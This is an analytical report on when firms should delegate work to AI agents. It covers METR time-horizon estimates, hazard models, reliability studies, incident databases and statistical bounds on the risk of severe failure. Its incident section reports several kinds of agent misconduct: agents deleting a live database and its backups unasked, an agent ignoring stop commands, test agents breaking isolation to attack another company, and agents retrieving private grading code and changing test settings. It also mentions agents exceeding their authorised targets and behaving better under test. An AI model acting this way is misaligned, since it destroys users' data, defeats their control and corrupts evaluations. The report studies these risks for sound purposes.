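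Agents also cost money to run, and the saving is what remains after that cost. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. If the firm's job takes a person four hours at $60 an hour, or $240 in total, delegating it saves $200 only if the computing and the time spent on instructions together cost no more than $40.

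### How METR estimates a time horizon

An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

To estimate time horizons, METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) lists 228 tasks in the version METR used until May 2026, with about four human attempts at a typical task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure instead.

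Each agent then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and a program scores each run as a pass or a fail. METR's staff also look for runs in which the agent passed by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length *t* at which the formula gives a 50% success rate, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the formula equal to 80% gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *β* is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

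A horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent takes to do it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the work, like a contractor or a recent hire. A job that takes an experienced employee two hours may therefore count as longer on METR's scale, and an agent may be less likely to complete it than the agent's horizon suggests.

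Individual horizons are quite uncertain. METR estimates that a different selection of tasks could often halve or double them. When it left out the publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. The trend in horizons over time is more stable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results, allowing for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

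Equal steps on the scale also don't represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026 the best agents were nearly too capable for METR's test to measure. None of the tasks took a person more than 30 hours, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's update, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

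*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. In 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the doubling time at about seven months.

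METR's headline horizons are for 50% success, so a working week presumably means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. The 80% horizon is much shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, it was 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon of 59 minutes. For Opus 4.6, it was little more than an hour, roughly a tenth of the 50% horizon of 12 hours. At the same ratios, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of four to ten hours.

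The agents did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but this is harder where nobody can define success precisely or confirm it quickly. A horizon measured on software tasks may therefore not hold for work such as negotiating with a supplier.

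### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

Even an 80% success rate is far below what the firm in the example needs. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. The result would also be much more sensitive to faulty tasks. If one task in 100 is impossible because of a mistake in its instructions, even a perfect agent cannot exceed 99%.

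Higher levels of reliability are even harder to measure. One of METR's evaluations takes about 1,000 runs, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs would appear in only about one such evaluation in ten.

Agents also occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and METR's curve does not allow for this. METR tried a version that caps the success rate at 99.5%, inspired by research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. If agents have such a ceiling, they have no 99.9% horizon, because they cannot reach that success rate on tasks of any length. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the ones it measures, but a firm would still not know how long those horizons are today.

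### Delegated work at OpenAI

Companies can also count how often agents finish real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The benchmark suggests about the same success rate on tasks more than ten times as long.

Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a trained model. eWeek reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Delegating these tasks still saves time, but less than if nobody had to watch the agent.

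Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He estimates that the benchmark trend implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes.

Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from a different index, which combines many benchmarks, and METR did not measure it. When he matched the estimates to the models the companies were using, the gap shrank to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. METR's own ratios suggest a similar gap, since four to ten hours is 20 to 50 times as long as 12 minutes.

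Naam thinks the gap arises because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can score. METR partly agrees, having found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

Naam also responds to three objections: that the index may be a poor measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to test whether it is far ahead. Impossible tasks could account for much of the gap in 80% horizons. If one request in five is impossible, an agent that never fails at a feasible task still succeeds only 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon is close to zero. Impossible requests would distort a 50% horizon less, and the gap there is still more than tenfold. Naam's broader point therefore holds at least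 for research at AI companies, even if his largest ratios are too high.

### The constant-hazard model

There is no direct measurement at a 99% success rate, so a firm needs a model to extrapolate from 50%. The simplest comes from the Oxford researcher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which starts from a task made of *n* equal steps. The agent must get every step right and has the same independent chance *r* of doing so at each one, so its chance of completing the task is *r*ⁿ. Doubling the length of the task squares that chance. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

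If the steps are very small and *t* is the task's length in human time, the chance of success becomes

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

Here *λ* is the *hazard rate*, the chance of failure per unit of task length, given no failure so far. *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and it works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. The horizon for any other success rate *p* is

*T*₅₀ × ln *p* / ln 0.5

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, this gives horizons of about 13 hours at 80%, 35 minutes at 99% and 21 seconds at 99.99%. Beyond 99%, each additional nine of reliability makes the horizon about ten times shorter. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, agents reach each additional nine about two years after the last. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the gap would be about one year. If that trend continued, agents would reach a 40-hour horizon at 99.99% nearly four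 years after reaching it at 50%.

Ord proposed the model as a rough first approximation, and he has since changed his mind. Another analyst, Gus Hamilton, fitted a curve with one more parameter, *κ*, so that

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*κ*)

A *κ* of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower value means the hazard falls as the task goes on. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all.

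The change makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a very large difference at high reliability. Each column below is based on a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last column uses METR's curve, with an 80% horizon one tenth as long as the 50% horizon, the same ratio as for Opus 4.6.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (*κ* = 0.6) | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |
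| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours | 1 hour |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 70 seconds |
| 99.99% | 21 seconds | 0.06 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

The bottom row is useful mainly as a warning, because no task takes a person three hundredths of a second. Curves that fit the data about equally well give horizons that differ by a factor of several hundred at the reliability the firm cares about, and nobody can infer that reliability from a 50% horizon.

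### Tasks that always succeed or always fail

Tasks of similar length can carry very different risks of failure. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If tasks of that length were all equally risky, each run would be roughly a coin toss, and only about 3% of tasks would have the same result in all six runs.

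The same pattern holds across the whole data set. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Much of an agent's failure rate therefore depends on which task it gets, and less on luck during the run.

This makes it hard to say how the hazard changes during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 80 hours on easy tasks and five hours on hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. It succeeds on 73% of five-hour tasks. A constant hazard would predict 28% at 20 hours, but the agent succeeds on 45%, because nearly all the successes at that length are on easy tasks. The hazard appears to fall when the results are combined, although it is constant within each task.

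Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves that any curve of METR's type with a *β* of 1 or less could come either entirely from tasks with constant hazards or from tasks with rising hazards, so neither of Ord's conclusions about what happens during a run follows from the curve alone. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, and gives the number of steps no special role.

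Experiments can separate these explanations better than a benchmark can. Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which every step depended on the one before. The model got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task was 24 steps long, but in only 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. A second model showed a larger drop. The longer lists of numbers in the instructions seemed to account for the largest part of the effect, so a long task was harder from the start and also gave the model more chances to fail.

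*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also varied task length, in more than 10,000 controlled runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell by a roughly constant proportion with each added unit of length, as the constant-hazard model predicts. In the other eight, it fell more suddenly, with strong models close to perfect up to some critical length. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. A constant hazard therefore describes many individual kinds of task reasonably well, but each kind needs its own rate.

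A firm that delegates one kind of job 2,000 times a year can count how often the agent completes that job, which is much more informative than a horizon averaged over 228 unrelated tasks. The firm needs a lot of runs, though, because an agent with a 90% success rate would still pass six in a row more than half the time.

### Whether length is a reason to refuse

The *p* in the break-even rule is the probability of a severe failure, whereas these figures cover all failed runs, of which severe failures are a small subset. With a constant hazard and a 40-hour half-life, an agent fails 6.7% of four-hour jobs. If the firm's run is a four-hour job, a 1 in 10,000 risk of severe failure means that about one failure in 670 is severe.

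Suppose severe failures also have a constant hazard, *μ* per hour of human work, and that delegating saves *s* per hour. For a task of *t* hours, the chance of a severe failure is very nearly *μt* as long as it is small, so the firm should delegate when

*s* × *t* > *μ* × *t* × *L*

The task length cancels, leaving *s* > *μL*. In the example, each hour of work saves $50 and has a 1 in 40,000 chance of costing $1 million, which is an expected loss of $25. A four-hour job saves $200 with an expected loss of $100, and a 40-hour job saves $2,000 with an expected loss of $1,000. A risk-neutral firm that accepts the four-hour job but refuses the 40-hour job because its expected loss is ten times larger overlooks that the saving is also ten times larger.

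Length does matter if the saving grows more slowly than the task. Suppose a finished job saves $50 per hour of human work, an unfinished one saves nothing, and the risk of severe failure applies for the job's full length whether or not the agent finishes it. With a 40-hour half-life, the firm gains about $22 per hour of work on a four-hour job after expected losses, $10 on a 20-hour job and nothing on a 40-hour job. It should not delegate longer jobs because ordinary failures become too frequent, even though the severe risk per hour stays the same. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of about three hours implies a half-life of only 2.7 hours, which would also be the longest job worth delegating to an agent like that.

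The possible loss may also grow with the length of the task, as Leeson's losses grew the longer he went unsupervised. If the firm could lose $250,000 for each hour of a job, a four-hour job would still put $1 million at risk, but an eight-hour job would put $2 million at risk. The expected loss per hour would then rise with the job's length and, at eight hours, equal the $50 saved per hour. Longer jobs would not be worth delegating, even if the agent completed every one.

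It is doubtful that the risk of a severe failure grows with the time a task would take a person. A week-long analysis of copied data may include no action that could ruin the firm, while a payment that takes one minute includes at least one. In such cases, the firm learns more from listing the dangerous actions in a job than from timing it.

### Reliability and accuracy

A horizon also doesn't measure whether the agent's failures are predictable. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured this with twelve metrics, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They used the simulated customer-service desk and GAIA, which has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files.

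To measure consistency, they compared the five runs of each task. If *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed, the score for a task is (2*p̂* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because the score is meant to separate consistency from accuracy. An agent that succeeds on four runs out of five scores only 0.36. They also compared the actions the agent took and the resources it used on each run. To test robustness, they reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of data. To test predictability, they asked each agent, after it finished, how confident it was and compared its answer with the result.

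Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but many still gave different results when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

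The results for confidence matter most to a firm that wants to pass doubtful cases to a person. In recent models, stated confidence is closer on average to the real success rate. That alone doesn't help the firm pick out failures, because an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks could report 80% confidence on every one. On GAIA, models had not noticeably improved at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest models were worse.

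The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy is well supported for consistency, but less so for reliability as a whole. The overall score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, and different weights would give a different trend. It also excludes safety, which Rabanser and colleagues treat as a separate hard limit so that averaging doesn't hide rare catastrophes. Safety had clearly improved, with the most recent models breaking far fewer rules, so the headline result leaves out progress on the measure closest to severe failure.

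The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and stronger ones have appeared since. If the hazard is constant, increasing the half-life from 12 hours to 40 would cut failures on four-hour jobs from 21% to 7%. Performance on real work has also improved, but apparently more slowly. The rise from 23% to 46% at OpenAI implies that the half-life has slightly less than doubled since March, while a 3.6-month doubling time would have roughly quadrupled it.

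If agents keep getting more accurate, they will eventually become more consistent too. An agent that completes 99% of its runs must have an average consistency score of at least 0.96, no matter how its failures are spread across tasks. But a high completion rate does not limit how severe the remaining failures could be.

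## How often do agents cause severe losses, and how large are they?

### The documented cases

Most of what outsiders know about severe failures comes from single cases that a victim, a journalist or an AI company decided to describe. Apart from the Replit deletion, the main ones from 2025 and 2026 are these:

| Case | What the agent was doing | What was lost | Recovered? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
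| Amazon Web Services, December 2025 | Changing a live system | Use of a tool that shows customers their cloud costs | Yes | 13-hour outage |
| A Meta researcher's inbox | Sorting email | Many messages | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, March 2026 | Advising staff | Secrecy of sensitive data, allegedly exposed to unauthorised employees | Not stated | Not stated |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Coding | Live database and its backups | Yes, apparently in full | 30-hour outage |
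| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Taking a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI | Security of another company's systems | Not stated | A lawsuit against OpenAI |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Taking tests | Control of some research computers, and private grading code | Not stated | Not stated |

Accounts of what caused the Amazon outage differ. The Standard cites a Financial Times report that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Both accounts could be true, since an agent can delete only what its permissions allow. But if an employee with the same permissions could easily have made the same mistake, the agent added less risk than the outage suggests.

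The number of outages is disputed. The Decoder reports that a senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times there had been at least two, both "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the report of a second outage is entirely false.

PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses, came closer to a severe loss. A coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted its live database and the attached backups with a single command that nobody had asked for, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway, the cloud provider, says the agent took deletion to be a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but later restored it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim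 of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Without Railway's other copies, PocketOS could have lost months of its customers' records. The case is therefore better evidence that agents take dangerous actions than of how large the resulting losses are.

The researcher at Meta had told her agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. Huang (2026) explains in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that the agent's memory system dropped the instruction. The agent deleted her messages and continued despite several stop commands from her phone, until she ended the process by hand. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported AI harms, lists the other Meta case as an allegation.

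The July break-ins are harder to count. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 test agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been in contact, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than half of the runs ended in a severe failure if each agent counts as a separate run, but there was only one failure if the attack counts as a single correlated loss. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed that five agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed test settings and retrieved private grading code. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack.

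None of the cases in the table has a dollar figure. In the two outages, the main known loss was time, so they may not count as severe failures by the definition used here. A firm trying to estimate *L* would learn more by working out what losing its own database would cost than by averaging these cases.

### Why companies that use AI barely appear in the data

Much larger collections exist, but they mostly record other kinds of harm. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that deploy AI rarely appear.

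One likely reason is that incident databases draw heavily on news coverage, and harm to the public is much more likely to make the news than a wholesaler's agent paying the wrong supplier. Of the 346 cases that the AI Incident Database logged in 2025, 179 involved fake audio, video or images, according to TechRound (2026). The marketing news site PPC Land reports that unknown scammers and fraudsters are the most common deployers in incident reports, at 15.1%, compared with 4.6% for OpenAI and 4.2% for Google.

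Lawsuits leave out such losses for a different reason. A company whose agent wipes its own database has mostly harmed itself, so it may have nobody to sue. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares US federal court opinions about AI with the incident database. Intellectual property accounts for 28.79% of the opinions, but the closest incident category contains only two incidents (0.20%). Safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems make up about 26% of incidents and have no clear counterpart among the opinions.

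Insurance claims cover damage to the companies themselves, but they may not show how much of it AI caused. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that AI is not among the 20 largest causes of loss in claims data, and that the insurer Allianz thinks the true losses are larger. Claims staff may record a loss under cyber or product liability, and most insurers have no system for tracking AI's part in it. Allianz has some interest in warning of hidden losses because it sells insurance, but the classification problem is real. Its press release, carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *Allianz* (2026), gives examples that include vehicle accidents blamed on defective AI safety systems and shareholder suits over misleading statements about AI. Allianz expects such cases could easily cost insurers about $100 million in total, but neither example involves an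 agent that went wrong while doing a company's work.

Companies seldom report specific AI incidents. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and matched 1,901 of them to the securities filings of the companies involved. For system failures, which include errors and attacks, the filings had disclosed the relevant type of risk in 67% of cases, but a warning that AI may make errors does little to help estimate how often it does. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and only 1% led to a revised warning that referred to what had happened.

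All of these incidents had already become public in some other way. If an agent deletes an internal database and nobody outside the company notices, none of these sources will include the loss. Companies may barely appear because their losses go unnoticed outside the company or because their agents rarely cause large ones, and the data can't be used to tell which.

The most common incidents aren't necessarily the most severe. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies insurers with evidence on AI risk, coded 357 public incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 by type and severity. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that harmful outputs were a small share of the incidents but a disproportionately large share of the most severe ones.

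### Why a list of cases gives no rate

The probability of severe failure is the number of severe failures divided by the number of runs. A list of cases supplies only some of the failures and none of the runs. Suppose the public hears of five severe failures in a year:

| Runs in the year | Share of severe failures reported | Severe failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 10 | 50 | 1 in 200,000 |
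| 1 million | 1 in 100 | 500 | 1 in 2,000 |

The same five reports are compatible with two failure rates that differ by a factor of 100. The break-even rate in the running example, 1 in 5,000, lies between them, so it is clear that the firm should delegate if the lower rate is correct and refuse if the higher one is.

Many companies could not fill in the first column even for themselves. Huang cites a finding that nearly 80% of organisations that deploy autonomous AI cannot trace in real time what it is doing or who is responsible for it. The second column also changes over time. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a series of alarming announcements from AI companies in the months around the Hugging Face attack. Such a burst can mean that agents are failing more often or that companies have become more willing to disclose failures.

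Estimates also depend heavily on how an incident is defined. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents. Of these, 6,129 came from an OECD monitor that groups news reports automatically, and the researchers had to screen those reports for whether any harm had occurred. The other 2,872 came from two databases that people curate.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a national incident database modelled on the one American pilots use to report safety problems. It would record many more failures, including ones that never reach the news. Calculating a failure rate would also require companies to report how many times they had run agents, on what kinds of task, and with what access.

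### How a clean record bounds the risk

A firm knows its own number of runs, so it can at least work out how large its risk might be. The chance that *n* independent runs all pass without a severe failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is

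*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For the firm in the running example, it gives these figures:

| Clean runs | Time needed | Upper bound on the risk | Expected loss per run at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 days | 1 in 33 | $30,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 year | 1 in 670 | $1,500 |
| 15,000 | 7.5 years | 1 in 5,000 | $200 |
| 30,000 | 15 years | 1 in 10,000 | $100 |

After a first year without a failure, the firm still can't rule out an expected loss of $1,500, which is 7.5 times its $200 saving. It needs about 15,000 runs without a failure to show that the risk is below break-even.

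The firm probably won't get 15,000 runs without a severe failure, even though its agent is worth using. At the true risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance is only about 22%. One failure doesn't show that the agent is too dangerous, but it raises the upper bound on the risk after *n* runs from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the firm then needs about 23,700 runs in all, which take nearly 12 years.

The 95% bound is also stricter than a risk-neutral firm needs, because only its average estimate of the risk matters. If the firm starts by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its average estimate after *n* clean runs is 1/(*n* + 2), which falls below 1 in 5,000 after about 5,000 runs, or two and a half years. That starting assumption is very pessimistic, since it implies a 50% chance that the agent causes a disaster on most runs. A firm with good reason to expect a lower risk needs fewer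 clean runs, but its decision then depends more on that reason than on its own record with the agent.

Both calculations assume that the agent stays the same. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, there would be 25 doublings in seven and a half years, and hardly any firm would keep the same model that long. If the firm changes models every six months and restarts its count each time, it never has more than 1,000 runs to count, which puts an upper bound on the risk of about 1 in 330. It could carry the old count forward if it were confident that each new model was at least as safe on this task, but the old model's clean record doesn't establish that.

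The runs also need to be varied. If all 15,000 involve routine invoices, they are little evidence of how the agent will act when a supplier changes its bank details.

Pooling data across firms would help with the model changes. A hundred firms like this one together make 200,000 runs a year and would reach 15,000 runs in about four weeks. They would have to give their agents similar tasks and access, and report failures honestly.

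### What Waymo's record took

Users of AI agents mostly lack the data they would need to measure how often severe losses occur. Waymo has such data for its driverless cars. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo knows how far its cars have driven, injury crashes are hard to hide, and US regulators require companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Waymo can also compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, while few firms know how often their staff cause a severe loss.

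The distance in Waymo's analysis is enough to measure injury crashes well, but only just enough to learn much about deaths, which are rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning as the rule of three to road deaths. American drivers at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That is about the total distance in Waymo's analysis.

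Agent runs also vary more than miles of driving do. One run may summarise a document and the next may move money between bank accounts, so a rate per run means little unless the firm counts the two kinds separately. Doing so leaves fewer runs of each kind, which weakens the bound on each rate.

### Extrapolating from tests

Waiting for enough real failures would take too long, so researchers try to estimate how often rare behaviour occurs from a manageable number of tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test request, they estimate the probability that a model would misbehave, even when that probability is tiny, rather than only recording whether it does. They then study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

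Suppose the riskiest of 100 test tasks has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a severe failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 tasks will have a 1 in 1,000 chance, although nobody has tested that task or seen a failure. In experiments, Jones and colleagues could forecast several kinds of unwanted behaviour for up to about a thousand times more requests than they had tested.

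The method works best for a short answer, where a researcher can read the probability of a given text directly from the model. An agent's run may involve hundreds of actions, and the only practical way to estimate its risk may be to repeat it many times. The test tasks also have to resemble the real ones. If the dangerous situation arises only when two of the firm's systems disagree, and no test includes that, researchers can't predict it from the trend in the tests. An agent may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

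A second approach divides the severe failure into stages that are each common enough to measure. The firm might find from its logs that 1 run in 50 reaches a point where the agent could delete live data. In staged versions of that situation, the agent might choose to delete in 1 case out of 40. Restoring from backup might fail 1 time in 5. Multiplying these gives

1/50 × 1/40 × 1/5 = 1/10,000

A few hundred trials of each stage give a rough estimate of a risk that would otherwise take years to observe. But multiplying the stage probabilities is valid only if each one is measured given that the earlier stages have happened. At PocketOS, the command that deleted the database also deleted the attached backups, so a recovery rate from ordinary backup drills would have been badly misleading. If deletion always removes the backups too, the last factor is 1 instead of 1/5, and the firm's risk is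 1 in 2,000, well above break-even.

Both methods estimate only the failures that somebody thought to look for. They are most useful for comparing two agents or finding the riskiest tasks, and neither can show that an agent's failure rate is as low as 1 in 10,000.

### Are severe failures becoming rarer?

Reports of harm are rising fast. US lawsuits over generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). But people also use AI far more than they did, so harm per unit of use is the more relevant figure.

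In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure AI incidents per unit of use, much as road safety is measured in deaths per mile. They built an incident index from incident reports, lawsuits and the safety disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a usage index from user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

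The fall doesn't depend on any single source. When Trout and colleagues removed each series in turn, the 2025 ratio ranged from 11% to 31% of its 2023 level. Still, the comparison has only three yearly points, and it combines events as different as copyright suits and banned accounts. Most of the incidents involve consumers and chatbots. Trout and colleagues also suspect that underreporting has grown as AI becomes routine, which would exaggerate the improvement. In the one comparison that takes both parts of the ratio from a single company, the fall is much smaller. OpenAI's content-moderation actions and reports per message fell by 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. Better detection could explain the smaller fall, but the result still leaves the size of the overall decline in doubt.

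Tests of agents give more direct evidence. OpenAI tested how often its models went beyond the target they were authorised to act on, a behaviour that resembles the July break-ins. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and the later GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This drop fits the finding of Rabanser and colleagues that newer models break far fewer rules.

However, by the rule of three, a test of 100 attempts with no failures would only put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3%, which is 300 times the risk in the running example.

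Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are getting worse. In 2022 the prominent case involved an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google over false claims in its AI search results, saying it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of them. By 2026 the number of wrongful-death suits was growing.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the examples involve text instead of actions. The largest recorded loss also tends to rise as incidents accumulate, even if individual failures become no more dangerous. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2, then 3.8 times as many incidents make the largest loss about three times as big. A handful of headline cases is too few to distinguish that effect from a real increase in severity.

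There are better reasons to expect severity to rise. Firms give more reliable agents longer tasks and access to more valuable systems, so a failure can destroy more. This part of the increase is the firm's choice. If it gives a safer model the same task and access, *p* falls and *L* need not change. But a more capable agent can also do damage that a weaker one could not. Trout and colleagues point to Anthropic's Mythos models, which, with safeguards disabled or circumvented, found and exploited flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Such an agent may get past the limits a firm relied on when it estimated *L*. The Hugging Face attack reached a company that had no part in the test.

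The evidence therefore suggests that the rate of severe failure on a fixed task is falling, provided that the limits on the agent hold. It doesn't show whether the expected loss is falling or rising for agents with growing access.

Suppose the chance of severe failure in the running example fell by four-fifths, to 1 in 50,000, while the loss grew to $5 million. The expected loss would still be $100 a run, so a risk-neutral firm would be no better or worse off. But the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 25,000. The firm would need 75,000 runs without a severe failure, which would take more than 37 years, to confirm that its agent's failure rate was below that level.

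## When does it pay to check an agent's work?

### The value of a check

Suppose a reviewer looks at each run before it takes effect and catches a share *d* of the severe failures. Each check then prevents an expected loss of *d* × *p* × *L*. If it costs *c*, it pays when

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

In the running example, the expected loss from severe failures (*p* × *L*) is $100 a run, so a check that catches 80% of them is worth up to $80 a run, and one that catches 30% is worth up to $30. At $60 an hour, those amounts pay for 80 minutes and 30 minutes of a reviewer's time. The cost of a check, *c*, also includes false alarms. If one check in ten wrongly stops a harmless run and wastes $50, false alarms add an average of $5 to *c*.

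A reviewer who detects 80% of severe failures catches one per 12,500 runs, or roughly one every six years. If each check costs $20, the firm spends $250,000 for every $1 million loss it avoids. The checks are worth the money, but they cost $40,000 a year and almost all of them find nothing, so a manager looking for savings could easily cancel them.

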